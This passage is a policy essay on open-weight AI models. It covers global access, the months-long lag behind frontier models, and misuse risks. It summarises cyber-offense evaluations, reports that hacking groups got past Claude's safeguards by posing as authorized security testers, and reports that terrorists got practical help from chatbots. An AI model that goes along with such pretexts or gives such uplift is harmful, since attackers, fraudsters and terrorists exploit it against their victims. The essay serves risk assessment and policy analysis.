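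Munga's example from Uganda shows a poorer country's needs more directly. The developer of Sunflower, a multilingual model, built it on Qwen 3 but turned to Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The small Gemma models cost about as much to train but took less compute to run and could fit on a phone. They also handled speech, which matters where many people cannot read well. Munga concludes that African developers are choosing what China offers, but that this could change if American companies offered something better.

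*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats the same shift as a strategic problem because the United States has bet on frontier models, which could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. The developer in Uganda had the more ordinary problem of finding a model that worked on the phones people own.

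All of this is good evidence of demand but much weaker evidence of benefit. Downloads and changes of supplier show which tools developers preferred, but not whether patients, pupils or farmers ended up better off. Finding that out would take trials that compare the new tool with what those people used before.

### The fairness arguments

The simplest argument for access is that a finished model costs little to copy, so keeping it from people who could use it wastes most of its value. Anthropic points out that electrification and the combustion engine brought vast growth but also a great divergence in living standards. Countries that adopt AI late could fall behind in the same way, even if they eventually gain full access to it.

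Independence is a separate argument for open-weight models, and people in rich countries make it too. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) says these models would give Americans greater control over technology they rely on. Microsoft has an interest in the matter, since it sells the cloud services on which many customers would run the models. But the basic point is sound, because a foreign company can raise the price of a closed model or withdraw it, but can't take back an open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded.

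In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) replies that free weights can create a new dependence. She says Chinese companies give their models away and sell the products and services around them, as Huawei did with telecoms. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, welcomes a similar outcome and expects countries that adopt the models to accept China's technical standards and norms as well.

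This dependence will bind some users more than others. Sunflower's developer moved from a Chinese model to an American one when it suited the work, and a small team can do that more easily than a government that has built its data centers around one supplier. Dependence on hardware is harder to escape. CNAS notes that national data centers still rely on American technology. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 775 data centers outside the United States and concludes that a local data center does not guarantee sovereignty if a foreign company runs it.

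Another fear is that a few organizations will gain too much power over everyone else. Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the Oxford researchers, compares countries that control compute to oil producers, which have outsized influence on world affairs. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

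Open-weight models limit this power for everyday work, because customers who can switch are hard to overcharge. One investor told Axios that such models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. The remaining 5% could still matter a lot, since it would presumably include the hardest problems in research, security and strategy, where having a better model than a rival matters most.

### Does cheaper AI narrow the gap?

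More efficient methods do not, by themselves, help a small developer catch up with a large one. Suppose a university's compute stays fixed while a company's training compute grows 4x a year, about as fast as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total computing power has been growing. In Ho and colleagues' equation in *A Rosetta Stone*, better methods raise both developers' capability by 0.297 a year. The company's extra compute adds another 0.168 × ln 4, or about 0.23. The university's models improve at a little over half the company's pace, so they fall further behind every year. If the largest runs also gain the most from new methods, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the gap widens even faster.

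Those numbers are rough, since the 0.168 rests on only 12 models. The more important limitation is that the university doesn't have to rely on its own training runs. It can download the best published model, which closes most of the gap at once. Poorer countries therefore depend heavily on other people's willingness to publish models. The Jamestown Foundation argues that open release suits Beijing because China is short of computing power. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If the strategy changed or the firms ran out of money, users would keep the models they had but stop getting new ones.

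Whether falling behind matters depends on the use. A nurse who needs a reliable translation is better off once a cheap model can provide it, even if a company in California has better AI by then. A software firm in Nairobi that competes with one in California may gain nothing if its rival's tools improved more. Cheap AI helps most with needs like the nurse's, where no one is competing, and these include many of the most urgent needs in poor countries, such as basic medical advice and teaching.

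The people who gain access last may also be the least protected from others who misuse it. A model that can write well in a neglected language helps teachers, but it also helps fraudsters who previously could not write a convincing message in that language. The last people to gain access tend to have fewer digital skills, so they are probably less likely to spot the fraud, and their governments and banks may have less money to stop it. This is an inference from the skills figures, and the size of the problem is uncertain. If it is right, poorer countries would benefit more than rich ones from wide access, but weak safeguards would also harm them more.

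## How long before a frontier ability is within everyone's reach?

In tests published in 2026, open-weight models matched closed frontier models after a lag of roughly four to eight months. This lag is what matters to most people, since they can download a model that someone else has trained. A small organization that had to train an equally good model itself would probably wait years, and abilities would spread at that slower pace if companies stopped publishing weights.

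### Why big spenders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* starts by assuming, for simplicity, that every developer has to train its own model. The price of hardware determines how many operations a budget buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how much performance those operations yield. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a fixed level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a fixed budget buys more performance (the performance effect). For example, training a program to recognize photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021 a student could afford to match the 2017 result, while a lab with $1,000 could train something better.

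Pilz, Heim and Brown describe three developers with fixed budgets: a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a smaller firm and an individual. At first none of them can afford to train a model with a certain ability. One round of efficiency gains brings it within the company's budget, the next within the smaller firm's, and a third within the individual's. By then the company can train much more capable models and may have a second ability that nobody else can reach. The company therefore keeps its lead and will usually be the first to have a dangerous ability, but that ability still reaches everyone eventually.

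Real leaders do better than this because their budgets have grown much faster than other people's and they can keep their best methods secret. Their lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task barely improves the results.

Some dangerous capabilities may first appear outside the AI developers that spend the most. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, equivalent to four days on one H100. A university laboratory could afford to build related tools, which could help someone design a biological weapon.

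### When a lead protects people

A lead over attackers protects people better in cybersecurity than in biology. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction more precise by noting that some harms depend mainly on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, such as being able to automate a phishing campaign or guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon.

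Other harms depend on factors such as how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast, and how well the attacking program adapts when someone fights back. These factors have no obvious upper limit or depend on what the opponent has.

One attack can involve both a threshold danger and a contest. A criminal needs only a certain level of skill to write convincing messages in a foreign language, but the number that reach victims depends on the mail company's filters, which may run on a better model. Large companies can also run far more copies of a model than a criminal can, which helps them even after performance has reached a ceiling. So the date an ability becomes widely available matters most for threshold dangers, while the gap between the two sides at any given time matters most for contests.

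### The wait for someone who trains from scratch

A simple formula gives the wait for a developer who cannot download a suitable model. Suppose the first developer spends K on training, and the cost of matching the result falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the cost is K/g^t. A follower with a budget of B can afford it when that cost has fallen to B, so

t = ln(K/B) / ln(g)

If the first training run costs $1 billion, the waits in years are:

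| Follower's budget | Cost falls 3x a year | 10x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| $1 million | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| $10,000 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so having much less money adds less delay than one might expect. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls 10x a year, a developer with a hundredth of another's budget reaches it two years later. Uncertainty about g, the factor by which that cost falls each year, matters at least as much as the budget. For a follower with $1 million, published estimates of g imply a wait of anywhere from under two years to over six.

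Those estimates cover training compute but leave out cheaper chips. If hardware also delivers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, the waits for the $1 million follower shorten to 4.8, 2.6 and 1.6 years. But the formula counts only the final training run. The follower also needs data, skilled staff, money for failed experiments, and knowledge of the methods that made the saving possible. The results are therefore best read as the earliest date the follower could afford the run.

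### How long open-weight models take

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, smaller developers no longer have to train their own models. The time before a frontier ability is within everyone's reach now depends on how soon a company that can afford to catch up does so and publishes its weights.

Such companies use much less computing power than the leaders. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 11 times as high, though Epoch AI marks it as speculative. At 10x a year, the formula predicts a wait of about a year. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well. Distillation may explain part of why the wait was shorter than predicted.

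Three organizations have published most of the direct measurements. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects that group's estimates. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese company. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both models on hacking in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

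| Source | Models | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 |
| AISI | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
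| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The shortest estimates of the lag come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The test is lenient, because an open-weight model passes if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. If its central score must be higher than the other model's, the average lag is six months.

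Epoch AI gives two more reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, which then never appear in the index.

Estimates of a model's lag can depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, chosen before it saw the results, and put the lag at about eight months. Its method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, as if the models were students sitting the same exam. DeepSeek's model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a mathematics contest (97% against 100%) but scored much lower on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming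 language (44% against 78%).

GLM-5.2 had a similar problem. Its developer, Z.ai, rated it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar problems. Six to eight months therefore seems a safer general estimate of the lag than three or four, although it rests on few private tests.

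### Measuring the lag in hacking

AISI measured cyber skills in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, including finding flaws in software and breaking weak encryption. The 18 easiest suited a technical person with little security experience, and the 8 hardest called for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

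The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it, which was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. The newsletter Import AI (2026) takes the longer lag as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalize less well. That fits the PortBench results. But AISI gives this test less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall due to poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking skill.

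Open-weight models are also cheaper for an attacker to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so its results probably slightly understate their abilities. On the other hand, the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

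UK AISI / CAISI (2026) is a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 with a plan to publish the weights by the end of the month. Part of the test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model's score reflects how far it progresses from triggering a flaw to taking control of the program. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target, which the leading American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

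On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the British institute reported on in April, was the first model to complete the attack. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind it in achieving a first success, but was much less reliable than the two best closed models, which succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

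An attacker who can try ten times may need to succeed only once, though failed attempts on a real network could alert its owner. The two institutes call the results preliminary. They based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, and they tested the American models with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general benchmarks. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few good examples of hacking. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight ones. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability,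 which is a reason for doubt. Developers can also train models for hacking directly.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese labs are fine-tuning their open-weight models for cyber tasks while some American labs delay releases over security risks. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the best American models, on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4%, against 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

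In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combined cyber benchmarks into an index and found GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of half a year earlier, although the first of the scores above, taken alone, would suggest that the lag had disappeared. A half-year lag is close to the upper end of AISI's range from July. Barry and AISI used different tests, so the figures do not show that the lag has grown again.

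All these results concern the largest open-weight models, which need expensive machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on one consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, a new ability typically becomes available to anyone with a rented server after about half a year, and to people with a good gaming computer a few months later.

### What the lag leaves out

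The measured lags cover only abilities that open-weight models have already matched. The newest abilities may take more or less time to spread. AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Closed models have since jumped again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one would match them in the first half of 2027, but that lag isn't guaranteed to hold.

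General ability has risen quickly too. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record index score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The best score in the data from May was 159. The frontier gained about 15 points in half a year, almost twice the 8-point gap between open and closed models that Epoch AI measured in the spring.

Published lags also start from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had the model for months by then. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the company had the ability seven months before the open-weight model did. If the company had delayed the release until June for safety reasons, the measured lag would have been two months, even though the open-weight model arrived no sooner. Such delays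 could make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Holding a model back can also slow followers down, because they cannot distill a model they cannot access. This is one reason to expect that the strongest unreleased models will take longer to match, but outsiders have no good way to measure the delay.

### Will small budgets catch up anyway?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will almost catch up with the leaders even if they train everything themselves. They start from the diminishing returns to compute. A language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as training compute C grows:

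loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the last 1.7. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of what remains above that, so each one removes less than the one before.

Their example compares a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4x a year) and better algorithms (2.8x a year). The leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. An older version of the loss equation, with weaker returns to compute, moves the peak to about ten years.

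With the same numbers, the meek developer falls about 11 months further behind the leader every year. In year ten, the leader spends more than $300 million on a run. The cost of matching that run falls by a factor of 3.9 each year, so the waiting-time formula puts the meek developer over nine years behind. The gap in loss closes only because the leader's later improvements are tiny on that scale, so the conclusion depends on whether those improvements matter.

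The original paper offers some evidence that they don't. On multiple-choice exams, scores level off as models approach the maximum, and the gap between cheap and expensive models closes. Among commercial models, those priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best overall on MMLU-Pro, the broad exam that Mertens and colleagues also used. But that comparison is based on the price of using a model, and a model that is cheap to use may have been expensive to train. When Gundlach and colleagues used a model's size as a rough stand-in for training cost, the results were inconclusive, and the gap seemed constant or growing.

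In the 2026 follow-up, Fogelson and colleagues, including the original paper's three authors, show that the answer depends on how performance is measured. If a score has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows, the meek developer eventually catches up. If the score has no limit, the gap closes only when it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

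A model's lead in a skill can shrink by one measure and persist by another. A model that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a job of 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138 steps. The difference in accuracy is half a percentage point and can only shrink as both models approach 100%, but the better model can handle jobs twice as long. By one estimate, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A leader that can keep paying for that compute will keep its lead in long jobs.

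This also explains why a university with a fixed budget falls steadily behind on the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone*. That scale rises with the logarithm of compute and has no upper limit, so growth in spending that barely affects loss still widens the gap.

Chess shows both results. A chess program on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so a player who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a supercomputer. In a match between two programs, the one with more computing power may still have an advantage.

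Other objections affect how soon others catch up more than whether they do. Leaders may gain more from new methods because the savings grow with scale, and they may keep those methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues answer that scores with an upper limit still converge, as long as the methods available to everyone keep improving. They accept that convergence could take a long time and that the leaders may pull further ahead first. The original model already includes rapid growth in the leaders' spending, and that spending continues. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

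A more basic difficulty is that the loss equation describes models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that it applies to models that learn by trial and error or from other models' output, methods that could take them well beyond human examples. Developers now rely heavily on such training, so the equation may be of little use in predicting the abilities that matter most.

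The argument is most convincing for dangers that depend on reaching a threshold. If a certain level of skill is enough to help a novice make a weapon, small developers will eventually reach it, however far ahead the leaders are by then. The argument gives little reason to expect that a small developer could compete with a leader at long and difficult work or in a direct contest. Downloading a model is also a faster way for a small developer to gain an ability than training one. In the example, the meek developer needs most of a decade to reproduce what the leader can do in year ten, while open-weight developers have recently been matching frontier models in less than a year.

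## What serious harm can cheap or downloadable models help with?

The best-documented serious harm is hacking. Attackers have already used open-weight models to break into real organizations. Small models can also produce the text, images and voices used in fraud and disinformation. The evidence on biological weapons is more limited. The largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices, but it used models from mid-2025 and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

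### Compared with what?

A model that explains how to break into a computer adds little danger if a search engine leads to the same explanation. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that from alternatives already available to an attacker, such as web searches, textbooks, older models and hired help.

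A model can add risk by making attacks more likely to succeed or by leading more people to attempt them. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain crime with existing tools and 2% succeed. If a new model raises the success rate to 3% and doubles the number of attempts, successful crimes rise from two a year to six. The marginal risk is the four extra crimes, and a test that measured only the success rate would have missed three of them.

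*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists six steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds. An assessor describes the threat, estimates how much of the harm already happens, and checks how well existing defenses work. The assessor then gathers evidence of the added risk, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that research up to 2024 was too weak to establish the marginal risk of open-weight models in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that people who disagreed about the danger had often studied different steps.

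How much a model appears to help criminals depends heavily on what it is compared with. An open-weight model may be far more useful to a criminal than a search engine but hardly more useful than a closed model that is easy to trick. Comparing each new model only with the one before it is also risky, because ten small increases can add up to a large one that no single assessment would show.

### Fraud and disinformation on a home computer

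*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) compiled test scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models to see how quickly small ones were improving. Each score was an average over six benchmarks, and the best model scored 52%. The size a model needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to the tests.

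Puri then estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat past campaigns of fraud and manipulation with small models. The cases included automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. Puri broke each campaign into the posts, emails, images and voice recordings an attacker would have to generate, and measured how much computation each item took on an older Nvidia chip. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten of the older chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provided more computing power than the highest estimate for any campaign.

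So a shortage of computing power would not stop these campaigns, but the simulation does not show that they would succeed. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are capable enough to run them, and did not simulate the spam filters, banks and suspicious victims an attacker would face. An experiment Puri cites gives the assumption some support. In it, models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and about as persuasive as many larger models.

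The marginal risk is harder to estimate. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023, but reports of such crimes rarely identify the model used, and fraudsters ran these scams long before AI could generate text. A small model mainly saves labor by letting one person write to thousands of victims individually, in languages the sender doesn't speak.

### Recognizing a software flaw is easier than finding one

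In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of technology companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and did not release it to the public. If small open-weight models could do the same work, withholding Mythos would do little to protect that software.

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, argued that small or cheap models could do much of this work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and asked eight such models to assess it. All eight identified a serious flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion weights at each step and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The models had much more difficulty with a subtler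 flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, another operating system. One model worked out the whole problem and another got most of the way, but a third, which had done well on the FreeBSD code, labeled the OpenBSD code safe.

Semgrep, which sells tools that scan code for flaws, replied ten days after Anthropic's announcement. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested three leading closed models and two that the company calls open-source, with eight attempts each. Given the whole file that contained the OpenBSD flaw, no model fully identified it. The Qwen model mentioned the right function (a named section of a program) every time, but made it the main finding only once. On the FreeBSD file, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight attempts, but only after reporting a different flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked out more of the problem, but in only two attempts.

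The results improved a lot when Semgrep gave the models only the faulty function. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 then identified part of how the FreeBSD flaw works in all eight attempts, and Qwen did so in six. Semgrep's headline claim that the models needed "extremely revealing hints" somewhat understates this result, but real attackers don't start out knowing which function is faulty.

The two companies were mostly testing different skills. Recognizing a flaw only requires identifying what is wrong with a short piece of code that someone has already picked out. Discovering one also requires choosing where to look among what may be hundreds of thousands of files, and avoiding too many false alarms. AISLE's own follow-up shows that false alarms are a serious problem. When six models examined a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three reported a flaw in every run, and only one was right every time.

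Turning a flaw into a working attack, known as exploiting it, is a further step. AISLE asked its models how they would get around a practical obstacle that Mythos had overcome in the FreeBSD attack. None proposed the same solution. Several proposed others that looked plausible, but AISLE did not test them. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is better evidence because the models had to produce results. In that test, Kimi K3 never took full control of its target.

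Each company's conclusion suits its business. AISLE sells the kind of system that surrounds a model, and it says the advantage lies in that system. Semgrep found that models do better when conventional software first picks out suspicious code, which is close to what it sells. The results are compatible, though. Small models could analyze a flaw once somebody had pointed to it, and in Semgrep's tests even the leading public models did not reliably find one without that help.

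That limited skill is still useful to attackers. When a software maker publishes a patch, the changed lines show where the flaw was, so an attacker targeting organizations that haven't installed the patch faces a task close to AISLE's easier one. Attackers can also run a cheap model many times. Semgrep notes that a model that needs ten tries at a tenth of the price may still be worth using, though somebody has to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

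### Attacks on real organizations

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers. *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 one person broke into three organizations in five days. The victims, an American logistics company and two insurers, all used the same login software. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the hacker used a customized version of the open-weight model GLM.

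During short pauses between bursts of automated activity, the hacker fixed tools that had failed and used stolen data to plan the next step. The third break-in took 74 minutes and ended with the theft of passwords and security keys. A skilled person might have managed all this without AI, so the added effect of AI was probably to speed up the work and let one person do more. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said AI is largely "just doing what we already know", and that organizations with good basic security can detect and stop such attacks.

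Spies have used open-weight models on a larger scale. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign in which a group combined DeepSeek and another commercial model with ARTEX, free software that coordinates several AI agents in an attack. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organizations and penetrated deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. No government or victim has publicly confirmed this.

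Hackers have managed to misuse closed models too. CrowdStrike also studied four groups active between May and August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), they relied largely on Claude but also used DeepSeek's open-weight models, and they often got past the safeguards by claiming to be doing authorized security tests. One group compromised at least 15 organizations in a campaign against Argentine health care. In *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, Riley (2026) reported Anthropic's own warning that AI lets individuals run hacking campaigns on the scale of a state's.

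Because these groups could also use Claude, an open-weight model helped them less than a comparison with search engines would suggest. Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, though, Anthropic could close their accounts once it noticed the abuse. Public cases probably undercount attackers' use of open-weight models. CrowdStrike could identify the four groups' models because all four groups had left their servers open to the internet, and a careful attacker who runs a model on private machines leaves much less evidence.

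Two of the four groups had simple software around their models and still broke into many organizations. From this, CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on scaling up such a campaign is the budget for tokens, not engineering skill, according to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). If that is right, a group can afford to attack more targets as prices fall. In the British AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, an attempt with DeepSeek V4 Pro already cost a small fraction of one with a closed model.

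### Biology in a real laboratory

Models do very well on written biology tests, but making a biological weapon also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners acquire that skill. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other half had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

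Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the low rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

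Other measures pointed to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

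The models helped least with tasks that required the most accuracy. In a DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the steps into a complete project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home. An attacker with more time, or with some training in biology, might get much more help from the same model.

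The models have also changed a lot since then. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived in the last weeks of the trial, and the company has since reached GPT-6.2. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer mistakes in analyzing genetic sequences, one of the weaknesses they had observed. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. If open-weight models trail the leading models by about as much in biology as in general ability, models like those in the trial have been downloadable since early 2026. The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about what a novice could download at that time, but it is weak evidence about today's best models.

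Some newer studies test written plans, which is cheaper and covers more kinds of weapon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), non-experts write plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, on a fixed budget. But a plan that looks good on paper can still fail in practice. The gap between the models' written test scores and Hong and colleagues' laboratory results suggests this happens often.

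### Terrorism with ordinary weapons

The marginal-risk test applies to terrorism too. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, compared the answers of 27 models with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that about a third of nearly 2,500 answers gave real help beyond those searches. Fifteen of the models gave such help at least once with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The safest models were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so open-weight models were not always worse.

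The group asked each question only once and did not try to trick the models, so a persistent user would probably get more help. But it graded only the models' answers and did not test what people could do with them. It has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, with over 70 deaths. These cases are strong evidence that terrorists use AI, but much weaker evidence that the attacks depended on it, since some would have happened anyway.

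A case from Nigeria shows how hard it is to tell whether a chatbot's help made a difference. A commander of the militant group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how his fighters' motorcycles could cross the trenches around a military base. The fighters practiced and later captured the base, according to dexteringram's *the handler was the app*, which draws on a Cambridge study by Antonia Juelich based on interviews with 27 former militants. The group's own mechanics might have worked out how to cross without the chatbot.

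CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's overall effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much attention as chemical and biological ones. That seems reasonable given the cases so far, although a successful biological attack could kill far more people than any of them.

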